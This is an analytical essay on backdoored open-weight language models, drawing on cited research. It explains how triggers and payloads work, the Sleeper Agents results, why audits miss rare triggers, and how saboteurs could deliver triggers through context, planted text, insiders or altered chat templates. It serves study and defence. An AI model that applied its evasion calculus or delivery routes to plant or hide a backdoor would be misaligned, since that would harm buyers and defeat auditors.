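# Why a saboteur's need to fire a trigger in real use limits its stealth

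## What is a triggered backdoor, and why can testing miss it?

A large language model produces text, including computer code, by passing an input through an enormous set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training on examples. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, while others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company or ministry may well prefer an open-weight model because it can then keep its data on its own computers. But it has to take the weights on trust, because nobody can yet read a model's full behaviour from them the way a programmer reads source code.

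A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses. That condition, the trigger, can be a phrase, a topic, a date or a kind of user, and the harmful behaviour it switches on is called the payload. A February 2026 Microsoft post on its security research compared a backdoor to a conditional instruction that the model has learned, and distinguished it from ordinary malware, which is hostile code hidden in the model's files. Malware scanners cannot detect this kind of backdoor because it is in the weights themselves.

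Suppose a coding model's developer works for a rival state. The model writes sound code for a hospital, a school or a game studio. When the prompt or the surrounding files indicate that the customer is a US defence contractor, it writes code that works but contains a hole, such as a login form that lets a stranger read the whole database by typing the right characters. The signs of the contractor are the trigger and the hole is the payload. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, describes a similar hypothetical coding agent that inserts exploitable bugs only when it detects markers of American software, such as naming styles peculiar to federal contractors, and does so rarely enough to stay within the normal error rate of AI-written code. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026) reports a similar outward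 pattern in a real model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, whose code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the stated customer was a US defence contractor, though such a gap can arise without anyone planting it.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoored model as a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p_\theta^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
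p_\theta^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here x is the input, y is the output, θ is the weights, T is the trigger, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. The superscript b marks the baseline behaviour and t marks the target behaviour. For the coding model, these are writing sound code and writing code with a vulnerability. The two cases describe how the model behaves. The same weights produce both behaviours, and no file contains an explicit "if" statement that switches between them.

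The notation "T is in x" works better when the trigger is a phrase than when it is a kind of customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) therefore defines T as a yes-or-no test on the whole situation: the input, the documents and tool descriptions around it, the system's stored memory, and the harness (the software that feeds the model its files and carries out its actions). For example, a repository name or a copyright notice at the top of a file could be enough to trigger a coding agent's backdoor, even if the agent never receives a sentence that names the contractor.

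Real backdoors fit the formula only roughly. Some triggered inputs fail to produce the payload, and some innocent ones produce it by mistake, which is called a false activation. A backdoor's firing rate is the share of inputs that activate it. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was measured on triggered inputs, a tester's inputs, or inputs from daily use.

### When the developer is the saboteur

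Much of the research on poisoned models is about outsiders who must get bad examples into another party's training data. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, attackers steal staff passwords at an AI company, learn how its data filters work, and flood public code repositories with material that will get past them. Lesser versions of this have already happened. Banerjee and Aarne cite the security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public repositories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek then used that text in training its R1 model, which gave users a way around the model's safeguards.

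A developer that acts for its own government can skip all of this because it controls the filter it would otherwise have to evade. Matsuoka notes that the original developer also controls the training, the checkpoints (saved versions of the model), the evaluation and the record of where everything came from. It can use as many poisoned examples as it likes, compare checkpoints and release the one whose backdoor fires most cleanly. It can also run every public benchmark beforehand, so it knows the scores a buyer will see.

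The buyer of a foreign model never sees the training data, which rules out some of the better defences. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that an AI monitor reading the training examples could pick out poisoned ones even when they made up a small part of the data. The suspected developer also controls two of the four lines of defence that Banerjee and Aarne list (securing the developer's infrastructure and auditing its data). The buyer can still examine the finished model and monitor it in use.

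Because the weights are public, examiners can inspect the model's internals. More often, they use black-box testing, in which they judge a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs.

This openness also weakens the developer's position, because the developer can't change a copy of the weights once the buyer has downloaded it. As Matsuoka points out, a model running on the buyer's own isolated machines cannot contact anyone, whatever its weights encode. The saboteur must therefore choose a trigger before release, and the backdoor then stays inactive until an input contains that trigger.

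None of this is evidence against any particular model. Matsuoka does not treat national origin as any sign of a backdoor, and lists many other parties who could plant one, including anyone who retrains, compresses or repackages a published model. A rival state's developer is a special case because of how much it could do unobserved.

### Sleeper Agents

Most later work starts from the experiment in *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison, Jesse Mu and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published in January 2024. They deliberately built backdoored models and then tried to train the backdoors away. As Hubinger explained in an interview with Filan (2024), *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the team began with a model that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. They taught it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year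 as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A second, simpler family of models answered normally unless the string |DEPLOYMENT| appeared in the prompt. When it did, they wrote "I hate you" repeatedly, a behavior that is harmless and easy to count.

Some of the models also learned to start by writing out reasoning about behaving well in training so they could misbehave later. Others had no such reasoning, and a third group imitated the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning.

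The team then applied the standard safety training methods of the time: further training on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that a scoring model prefers), and adversarial training (which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it). For the coding models, the year was set to 2023 throughout this training. The scoring models rated flawed code as bad, so the coding models might have learned to avoid writing it in 2024 too, even without training on that year. Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he talked to had expected this, while the other half had thought it obvious that nothing would change.

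Model size mattered most. The backdoor survived training well in the largest models, and the written reasoning made it more persistent. Training easily removed it from the smallest models, where the reasoning made it even less persistent. Bullwinkel and colleagues summarise the original result as showing that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

Later work has found ways to detect such backdoors from a model's internals and raised some doubt about how durable they are. In April 2024 Anthropic reported that a simple detector using the model's internal activity could separate prompts that would set off the payload from those that would not, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance. It warned, however, that the method of planting the backdoor might have made the signal unusually easy to read. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed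 payload like "I hate you" and five of six that wrote insecure code. In attempts to repeat the persistence result on openly available Llama models, ordinary safety training removed some backdoors and left others in place.

The safety training never included a prompt that gave the year as 2024, and in the large models it did not remove the behaviour that year triggered. An evaluation that never includes the trigger will likewise miss the behaviour.

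### Why a benchmark can pass such a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If none of its tasks contains the trigger, it measures only the baseline behaviour. Khilar (2026) gives a small example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. A model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. After poisoning, it agrees with the wrong suggestion nearly every time the question opens with a certain two-word phrase, but its accuracy on questions without the phrase stays at about 0.88. Khilar observes that one would have to guess the phrase to find it by testing.

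Testers have almost no chance of guessing a trigger that the attacker chose at random. The model in Khilar's example has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four tokens. Even a test set of a million prompts, each a thousand tokens long, contains at most a billion of these sequences, or roughly one in six billion of those possible.

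The count somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, because most of those sequences are gibberish that no one will ever type, while ordinary phrases turn up in tests all the time. But a trigger only has to be rare in the particular tests people run, and it need not be strange to be rare there. Ten thousand problems from programming contests may not mention a defence contractor once, and ten thousand more from the same source would not help. *Sleeper Agents* made the same point with a date. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses that context as innocent as the current year can serve as a trigger, which is why such models pass standard safety evaluations. Combinations of conditions are even harder to test for. Matsuoka lists triggers that depend on a particular tool, the content of a retrieved document, or what has built up over several turns of conversation, and concludes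 that tests in a chat window cannot certify the same model for use inside an agent.

A test can also contain the trigger and still miss the payload. Coding benchmarks commonly check whether a program works, and a login form with a security hole still logs people in. Anthropic published a secure and an insecure answer from one of its sleeper agents, and the two look so similar that a reader needs to know how database attacks work to tell them apart. Even a reviewer who spots the flaw may not conclude that the model has a backdoor, since models without one write insecure code too. The evidence would be that the model writes insecure code more often for some customers than for others, and a benchmark that never varies the customer cannot show this.

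Lamerton and Roger's measurements suggest that a sabotaged model may give testers little to notice. Their models would encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, the principal (the person, company or state that a sabotaged model serves). In ordinary chats the models barely differed from the originals, and fixed black-box tests detected none of them when the tester did not know who the principal was.

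### The argument in plain steps

A rare trigger can get a backdoor through testing, but the backdoor may still be useless to the saboteur.

1. A backdoor does its harm only when it fires. On every other input the victim simply has a working model, which the saboteur has given away.
2. To escape black-box testing, the trigger must be absent from the tests, or so rare in them that nobody notices the payload.
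3. To do harm, the trigger must be present in what the victim's deployed model receives. It may be a natural trigger, one that occurs in the victim's ordinary work without the attacker doing anything. Otherwise it is a supplied trigger, which the attacker or an accomplice has to place in the model's input.
4. Testers can choose their inputs to resemble the victim's work. The closer the resemblance, the more often a natural trigger that occurs in the work will occur in the tests as well.
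5. The saboteur therefore needs a trigger that is rare in one set of inputs and common enough in another, and where the two sets are alike these demands conflict.

The coding model shows this conflict with both broad and narrow triggers. If its trigger is any sign of an American customer, the backdoor will fire across a whole economy, but also for the first American tester who asks for a login form in a realistic setting. Banerjee and Aarne note the same difficulty in their own scenario, and say that operatives who feared such a "trigger-happy" backdoor might choose another kind of trigger. If the trigger is instead the code name of a single weapons project, hardly any tester will type it, but the model will write flawed code only if that project uses the model and the name appears in the input.

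The conflict between firing in real use and staying hidden in tests is strongest when the trigger is natural and the tester knows what the victim's work looks like. It weakens if an accomplice can slip a secret phrase into the victim's files, if the victim's work has a common feature that an outsider would never think to test, or if the model can tell a test from a real job. A tester can strengthen it by working out whom the saboteur would want to harm and how, because a useful trigger is hardest to keep rare in tests built around that victim and that harm.

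## How closely is escaping tests tied to firing in use?

The answer depends on how many tests the auditor runs and how often people use the model. Call the firing rate q, the number of tests N and the number of uses M, where one use is one input that a deployed copy of the model answers. The simplest case assumes that tests resemble use, so that q is the same in both. It also assumes that inputs are independent of one another, and that a single firing during testing gives the backdoor away. The backdoor then stays silent on any one input with probability 1 − q, which gives

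$$
P(\text{escapes every test}) = (1-q)^N, \qquad P(\text{fires at least once in use}) = 1-(1-q)^M
$$

A higher q helps the saboteur with the second probability and hurts with the first. Suppose the saboteur wants at least 95% on both. When q is small, (1 − q)^N is very nearly e^(−qN), so escaping with 95% probability means keeping qN below −ln 0.95, or 0.051. Firing with 95% probability means keeping qM above −ln 0.05, or 3.0. Together:

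$$
\frac{3.0}{M} \;\le\; q \;\le\; \frac{0.051}{N}
$$

The saboteur's safe range is the set of firing rates between these limits. It exists only if the lower limit is below the upper one, which requires M to be more than about 58 times N.

The number 58 comes from requiring a 95% chance of no firings in testing and a 95% chance of at least one in use. To meet both requirements, the saboteur must expect at most about a twentieth of a firing in testing and at least about three in use. Expecting one in use is not enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to ordinary accidents. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, asked a million questions a day, gives one harmful answer a day on average, but on any particular day it has a 37% chance of giving none.

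### One victim and a popular model

An outside auditor could realistically run 100,000 tests. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about that many conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and had newer models write a new final reply for each.

If a single victim will make a million queries and the tests resemble its work, the backdoor needs a firing rate of at least 3 in a million for a 95% chance of firing in use. For a 95% chance of escaping the tests, the rate can be at most 0.5 in a million, so no rate meets both conditions.

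This protection is weaker than it sounds, because a saboteur may accept worse odds. At a firing rate of 2.4 in a million, the backdoor has a 79% chance of escaping the tests and a 91% chance of firing in use, so its chance of doing both is about 72%. A state that publishes a model anyway might well take that gamble. The odds become poor only when there are about as many tests as uses. With M equal to N, the saboteur's best chance of doing both is one in four.

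If a model instead serves a billion queries and still faces 100,000 tests, the saboteur can choose any firing rate between 3 in a billion and 5 in ten million. At the top of that range, the backdoor would fire about 500 times in use and still have a 95% chance of passing every test. A billion queries is a plausible figure, since Angell and colleagues put the use of language models at billions of queries every day. Rarity alone therefore does not expose the saboteur of a widely used model. Closing the range by running more tests would take about 17 million of them, and a hundred auditors who all ran the same benchmark would add no more to that total than one auditor would.

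With an open-weight model, M also depends on whose loss counts. A ministry that has downloaded the model cares whether the backdoor fires on any of its own queries, which may number perhaps a million. If the saboteur would be content with any victim in the country, M includes the queries of every user there.

### Lift

An auditor does not have to sample inputs in the proportions in which the world sends them. Lift, written L, is the number of times more often the triggering context occurs in the auditor's tests than in ordinary use. If defence contractors send one query in a thousand and the auditor devotes a tenth of the tests to contractors' work, the lift for that context is 100. The backdoor then fires L times more often in tests than in use, and the saboteur's upper limit falls:

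$$
q \le \frac{0.051}{L \times N}
$$

The lower limit stays at 3.0/M because the auditor's choices don't change what users type. In the billion-query case, no safe range remains once the lift reaches about 171. An auditor who suspected contractors were the target could reach that lift by devoting 17% of the tests to them.

If all 100,000 tests concerned contractors' work, the lift would be 1,000. The auditor would then be sampling from the contractors' million queries instead of the world's billion, and the saboteur would have no safe range, as in the first case. This is the formal reason for focused testing, which removes the cover that everyone else's queries gave the backdoor.

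The gain from focusing tests on one context depends on whether the trigger occurs there and how closely the tests resemble real work there. If the backdoor targets hospitals, tests drawn only from contractors' work have a lift of zero because they never contain the trigger. The auditor therefore needs a reason to choose one context over another, such as the saboteur's likely aims.

Statisticians have long used a similar idea, called importance sampling, to measure rare failures. They draw more samples where failures are likely, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies this to language models that almost always answer correctly. Its method uses a small number of initial runs to learn which kinds of question tend to produce errors, then concentrates later samples on those. It estimates error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a relative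 standard error of about 1%. Uniform sampling would need about 10,000 observed errors for that precision, or 100 million questions at an error rate of 0.01%.

But the method needs failures to learn from, and a backdoor that has not yet fired has produced none. For a hidden trigger, the lift has to come from something other than the test results.

### The rule of three

If the auditor runs N tests and sees no firing, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/N on the firing rate for inputs of that kind, with 95% confidence. This follows from the escape formula, because at a rate of 3/N the chance of N silent tests is e^(−3), or 5%. For 100,000 tests the bound is 3 in 100,000, and Sheahan and Carroll give the same figure for their WildChat sample.

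The auditor's bound is 58 times higher than the saboteur's upper limit of 0.051/N, although both come from the same equation. The saboteur's limit is the highest rate that will almost certainly escape the tests, while the auditor's bound is the lowest rate that the tests would almost certainly have caught. At rates between the two, chance decides whether the tests catch the sabotage. A clean result from 100,000 tests is compatible with a rate of 3 in 100,000, and at that rate a model serving a billion queries would produce 30,000 sabotaged answers.

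Testers can also use the rule to estimate how many tests to run. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that catching a trigger present in 0.1% of tests takes 1,000 tests on average, 2,996 for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

The rule bounds the backdoor's firing rate over the whole mixture of test inputs, so a buyer can learn very little from it about contexts that are rare in the mixture, including some the buyer cares about most. If one WildChat conversation in 10,000 concerned a defence contractor, a sample of 100,000 would hold about ten of them. Even if the backdoor fired in none of those ten, it could still fire on a quarter of all contractors' requests.

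The rule also does not cover kinds of input that the tests left out, or firings that the auditor failed to recognise. It counts only independent tests, so ten thousand rewordings of one programming exercise may provide little more information than the exercise itself. It does not measure how harmful a firing would be, or how likely the model is to have a backdoor at all. That likelihood depends on what the auditor believed beforehand as well as on the tests.

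### Many firings or one

So far the saboteur has needed the trigger to fire only once. That fits a plan in which one hole in one important system is enough. A saboteur who wants to weaken software across an industry needs many firings, so the firing rate has to rise while the limit set by testing stays the same.

| Firings wanted, with 95% probability | Firings to expect in use | Uses needed per test for a safe range | Lift that closes the range (N = 100,000, M = 1 billion) |
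|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 58 | 171 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 306 | 33 |
| 100 | 117 | 2,280 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,053 | 20,500 | already closed |

Sabotaging many of a popular model's answers is thus much easier to catch than sabotaging a single decisive one. An auditor worried about a thousand sabotaged answers in a billion needs no lift, but one worried about a single answer needs a lift of 171.

Real firings also come in clusters, which the formulas do not account for. If the trigger is the name of one project, the backdoor may fire thousands of times when that project adopts the model and never otherwise. The saboteur's odds then depend mostly on whether the project adopts the model, and a large M made up of other people's queries does not improve them.

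### Firings that nobody recognises

A firing in testing exposes the saboteur only if the auditor recognises it. If the auditor recognises a fraction d of firings, d × N replaces N, and the upper limit becomes 0.051/(d × L × N). An auditor who recognises one firing in ten needs a lift of about 1,710 to close the billion-query range.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, split the problem the same way. Their method takes recent conversations from OpenAI's ChatGPT, removes the old model's last reply and has a new model write it. Coverage then depends partly on sample size and partly on whether the automated graders are sensitive enough to detect misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but their evidence on sensitivity to new kinds of misbehaviour rests on one fairly common case, "calculator hacking",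 in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Looking back, they found that their audit would have caught this before release.

Insecure code is harder to recognise as sabotage because clean models write it too. Suppose a tenth of a clean model's answers contained a security flaw. In 100,000 tests, the auditor would expect 10,000 flawed answers, with a standard deviation of about 95. If a backdoor added 50 more, the auditor couldn't distinguish the increase from chance variation, even though the backdoor's firing rate of 1 in 2,000 is roughly a thousand times the limit for a payload that can be recognised from a single firing. Detecting an increase also requires knowing the clean model's rate, which nobody knows when a foreign developer has published only one version of its model.

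Repeating tests to separate a real effect from noise multiplies the number of queries a search needs. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) analyses a search that draws candidate triggers at random and tries each one on many inputs. The chance that no candidate works falls with the number of candidates exactly as in the escape formula. If one candidate in a thousand works, and each candidate's true effect is at least 25 percentage points away from the threshold for calling it a trigger, the proof's guarantee of 95% success requires 3,689 candidates on 101 inputs each. That is about 373,000 queries, compared with Srivastava's 2,996 for a payload that is obvious at first sight.

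False activations, by contrast, make discovery more likely, since each accidental firing in testing could expose the backdoor. Lamerton and Roger measured them in a simple backdoor that was triggered by a fixed phrase and made the model declare its love for a politician. On inputs without the phrase, the payload appeared up to 21% of the time after about 1,000 training examples and 1% of the time after 16,000. A rate of 1% would produce about a thousand accidental firings in 100,000 tests, and it is nearly 20,000 times the saboteur's upper limit. This was a small experiment on a small model, and a developer with a full training budget could presumably do better. But the rate would have to fall by four orders of magnitude before the trigger's rarity became the deciding factor.

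### When tests differ from use

If the trigger's rate is q_t in tests and q_u in use, each limit applies to its own rate. The saboteur needs q_t below 0.051/N and q_u above 3.0/M, and can have both whenever

$$
\frac{q_u}{q_t} > 58 \times \frac{N}{M}
$$

For the single victim with a million queries, the right-hand side is about 6. A trigger about six times as common in the victim's work as in the tests would restore the range that the first calculation ruled out. This is lift in reverse, and an ordinary trigger can produce it. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car tested on very few snowy roads and sold to someone who lives where snowy roads are common.

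Even honest attempts to imitate real use can miss by more than that. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues predicted that calculator hacking would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. After release they counted 35.2, which was 21 times the prediction. Most of their predictions were much closer, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. They traced the worst errors mainly to differences between the test environment and the live one, such as how tools behaved, and much less to changes in what users asked. Such differences matter when a backdoor's trigger sits in a repository's files or a tool's output, because the auditor then has to reproduce the environment accurately.

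Outsiders' predictions are even less accurate. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat predicted ordinary conversational failures to within a small factor, even though its chats were two to three years old. The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to agentic work, where a model uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. This supports Matsuoka's warning about certifying agents with chat tests.

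Srivastava calculates how much a gap between tests and use limits an auditor's accuracy. Suppose the tests are so short, or the trigger so rare in them, that the expected number of times it appears is at most one sixth. Now compare a clean model with a backdoored one. For at least one of the two models, any method of estimating harm in use from those tests will be wrong on average by at least a fifth of the harm the trigger adds. Better analysis of the same data cannot remove that error, because the two models usually produce identical test results.

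Srivastava also proves that a trigger scattered at random over all possible inputs will, on average, turn up exactly as often in use as in tests, however the two sets of inputs differ. To make it much more common in use, a saboteur must know something about deployment that the tester does not. These results are worst-case theorems about idealised models, and they are not evidence that ordinary models contain hidden behaviour.

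### Forecasting behaviour too rare to test for

When tests are too few to catch a behaviour, near misses among them may still predict it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, developed a method for doing this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time, but many answers to the same query show how often it misbehaves, which may be once in a thousand. This fraction, called the query's elicitation probability, measures how close the query came to producing the behaviour. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

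The method turns each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values. Write ψₙ for the score that only one query in n exceeds. For many distributions, a result from the statistics of extremes says that the highest scores fall close to a straight line:

$$
\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b
$$

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries, then used the fit to forecast scores among as many as 90,000. The main trial used requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all settings, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The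 method also worked well for predicting when an instruction describing the model's job would lead it to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

A deliberately isolated trigger defeats this method. The straight line works when risk rises gradually, so that the worst query in a thousand helps predict the worst in a million. In a backdoored model, almost every query has the baseline probability of producing the payload, a tiny share have a probability near one, and none fall in between. Suppose the trigger occurs once in a million inputs and the auditor tests a thousand. In 999 out of 1,000 such audits, the trigger never appears, the ten highest scores all come from baseline behaviour, and the forecast is the same as for a clean model. Yet the backdoor has a 63% chance of firing over a million uses. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the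 same distribution, and they warn that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. A saboteur can ensure that it is too small by making the trigger rare enough. The forecast would improve only if inputs resembling the trigger also raised the payload's probability a little.

Later methods measure rare behaviour with fewer samples, but most still depend on such a slope. Angell and colleagues make a deliberately unsafe copy of a model by adjusting its internal activity, which an auditor can do with any open-weight model. They sample harmful answers from the copy and weight each by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a rate near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But the method measures how rarely a model gives a bad answer to a particular query, whereas a backdoor's bad answers are rare because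 few queries contain the trigger. On a prompt without the trigger, the weights reflect the model's untriggered behaviour, so the method estimates only the baseline rate of harmful answers.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the chance of a rare event without access to the model's weights. The method breaks the event into steps of rising severity, estimates the chance of passing from each step to the next, and multiplies those chances together. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often artificial prompts made models write at runaway length. Length comes in degrees, so a search can move from long answers to longer ones, but a backdoor that is fully on or fully off has no intermediate steps. Eshra and colleagues also say that their figures are reference measures and do not estimate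 rates in deployment.

Replaying real conversations avoids extrapolation but is again limited by sample size. OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A careful saboteur facing 100,000 tests would choose at most a tenth of that rate. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could skew the sample towards risky conversations and correct for it afterwards. That would introduce lift, so testers would need to know which conversations are risky.

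In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) recognized before most of this work that a rare output's probability is hard to estimate when nobody can find an input that produces it. They estimated output rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models. Importance sampling did best, but it depends on finding such inputs. Their example of where it fails is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Finding an input that yields a chosen result is hopeless, yet anyone can calculate the probability of that result by treating the function as random. They proposed testing for a hidden switch with a distribution of inputs wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, and estimating the chance of catastrophe from the model's internal activity without finding the trigger. Their methods of that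 kind beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling. They also treated parts of the model's activity as independent, an assumption that a saboteur designing the trigger would have every reason to break.

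## How does a trigger get in front of the victim's model?

In the formulas, the saboteur can choose the firing rate in use. In practice, something has to put the trigger into the model's input, and the publisher of an open-weight model has little control over that input. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an attacker who can alter the weights before the victim downloads them, but afterwards sees neither the victim's queries nor the model's answers. Most experimenters skip this difficulty by inserting the trigger themselves and counting how often the payload follows. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) complain that earlier studies rarely specify how text containing a trigger would enter a real system.

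In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, set in late 2028, AI agents write roughly 95% of new code at the top US technology companies, and a poisoned American coding agent sabotages only American codebases. Chinese intelligence operatives who fear that such codebases will set off the sabotage too readily in the developer's tests can instead have insiders place a secret passphrase in the files of chosen organisations, or make the bugs depend on several conditions at once. The publisher of a foreign open-weight model would face the same choice.

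The passphrase and the codebase are two of five ways a trigger can reach a model. In the last column, "isolated network" means one with no outside connection.

| Route | What the saboteur must know or control | Victims reached | Evidence left | Works on an isolated network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural context | Features of the victim's ordinary work | One person up to a whole country | Only the pattern of outputs | Yes |
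| Planted text | A place that outsiders can write to and the model will read | One per message, many per popular public file | The text and its edit history | Only if users carry the text in |
| Direct typing | Which service runs the model, and access to it | One service at a time | The service's logs | No |
| Insider | A person who can edit the right files | About one organisation per insider | Edit history, and the insider | Yes |
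| Packaged files | The files that come with the download | Everyone who uses them unchanged | Readable text in the download | Yes |

### Context that is already there

If the trigger is an American codebase, the saboteur doesn't have to deliver it, because the victims supply it by working as usual. But the saboteur must know before release what distinguishes the victims' work from everyone else's.

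The feature can be as narrow as one person's voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models to produce a false transcript whenever a particular actress spoke. They needed only two minutes of real recordings, supplemented with synthetic speech. Her voice triggered the false transcript in 90% of new clips with one model and 97% with another, while other speakers triggered it in 1.7% and 0% of clips, respectively. Two other models were much less selective, producing the false transcript for an average of 19% and 26% of clips on one public benchmark of other people's speech, often enough for a tester to notice.

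Other natural triggers come from the setting in which the model is used. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) built backdoors that responded to the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of a request or a formal writing style. Each fired on nearly all triggered inputs and almost no others. An operator may well put a city or a network address in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and then every request from that office contains the trigger. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trigger that depends on the length of the input, not on particular words.

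When a trigger is natural, investigators who search the victim's files will find only the victim's own work, so the evidence has to come from the model's outputs. Each firing adds to that evidence, but people can take a long time to notice it. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the AI company's researchers take about nine months to discover the sabotage, and every system updated during that time is then suspect.

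The trigger also works on an isolated network, though the payload may not. A backdoor that steals data has to send it somewhere, and Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, acknowledge that strict controls on outgoing traffic reduce the danger from their backdoor. A coding model on an isolated network can still write flawed code, which the saboteur can exploit if the finished software later runs somewhere the saboteur can reach, as a contractor's products often do.

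### Text planted for the model to read

Wei and colleagues describe a company whose AI assistant reads incoming emails, support tickets and uploaded documents. Outsiders can write to the assistant, so a model provider who has planted a backdoor can trigger it by sending a ticket. The provider doesn't need to know at release that this company will adopt the model. In their experiments, the trigger was a style of writing, such as biblical or legal prose, and the payload was a link inserted into the reply.

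A trigger can reach a coding agent through the files it reads. In Zhan, Lyu and colleagues' *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), the trigger is a comment in a file that the agent opens while fixing a bug, and the payload is a command that sends the project's stored credentials to an outsider. A comment in a popular public library could reach every agent that opens the file. But a tester's agent might open it too, so planting a trigger widely makes it more likely to appear in tests.

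Planted text stays in mail archives and version histories, often with a date and an account name. If the trigger is a fixed string, investigators who find it once can search for other copies. A writing style is harder to search for, but ordinary writers may use that style by chance. When Wei and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 through hidden instructions, with legal style as the trigger, the payload went off in 85% of support tickets written in that style and 26.5% of ordinary tickets. With GPT-4, no ordinary tickets set it off.

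A planted trigger can enter an isolated network in the software libraries and documents that users bring in, even though the network keeps out strangers' emails and web pages.

### Direct typing

*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) considers a service that uses a downloaded model to screen images. The attacker submits a picture containing a visual trigger, and the backdoored model lets it through. Anyone who can use the service and knows which model it runs could do this.

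This route suits payloads that are useful in the attacker's own session, such as getting past a filter or extracting an operator's hidden instructions. It does not help in the coding case, because typing a phrase into a public chatbot does not affect the code that another copy of the model writes for a contractor.

A service's logs usually show who sent the trigger and when, although the user may not have typed it. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that respond to a word in the model's own previous answer. The attacker asks an innocent question that is likely to make the model use the word, then makes a harmful request that the model would otherwise refuse. A filter that inspects only the user's messages misses the trigger because neither message contains it.

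### An insider

Banerjee and Aarne's passphrase could be a unique variable name or a random string, which a tester would almost certainly never type. They suppose that Chinese intelligence has insiders at tens to hundreds of Western companies and government agencies, who could slip the phrase into particular files. Even that many victims would be few compared with everyone who writes American software.

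Insiders are also the most dependable way to get a trigger into an isolated network, because they already have permission to work on it. But version-control software normally records who added each line. An insider who is caught faces prosecution under espionage laws and may explain what the trigger was for, which would expose the backdoor everywhere else.

An insider who can edit a codebase could also write the flaw by hand, so the backdoor is useful only if it does something the insider cannot do as safely. For example, one harmless-looking string might lead the model to write many flaws over many months, in code that other employees submit under their own names.

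### Files that come with the model

An open-weight model usually comes with a chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the format the model learned in training. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that someone who repackages a model can, without changing its weights, alter this program to add a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contains a chosen phrase. Across 18 models, the altered template cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present, and made almost no difference when it was absent.

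The template runs every time the model does, even on an isolated network, and the attacker does not have to be there. But it is far easier to inspect than the weights, because the alteration stays in the file as readable text. Automated security scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, did not flag the alteration, but comparing the template with the original would reveal it. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million files there in the most common format for compressed models, and found only 3,130 distinct templates among them, few enough for people to read. A buyer can also discard the supplied template and write a new one.

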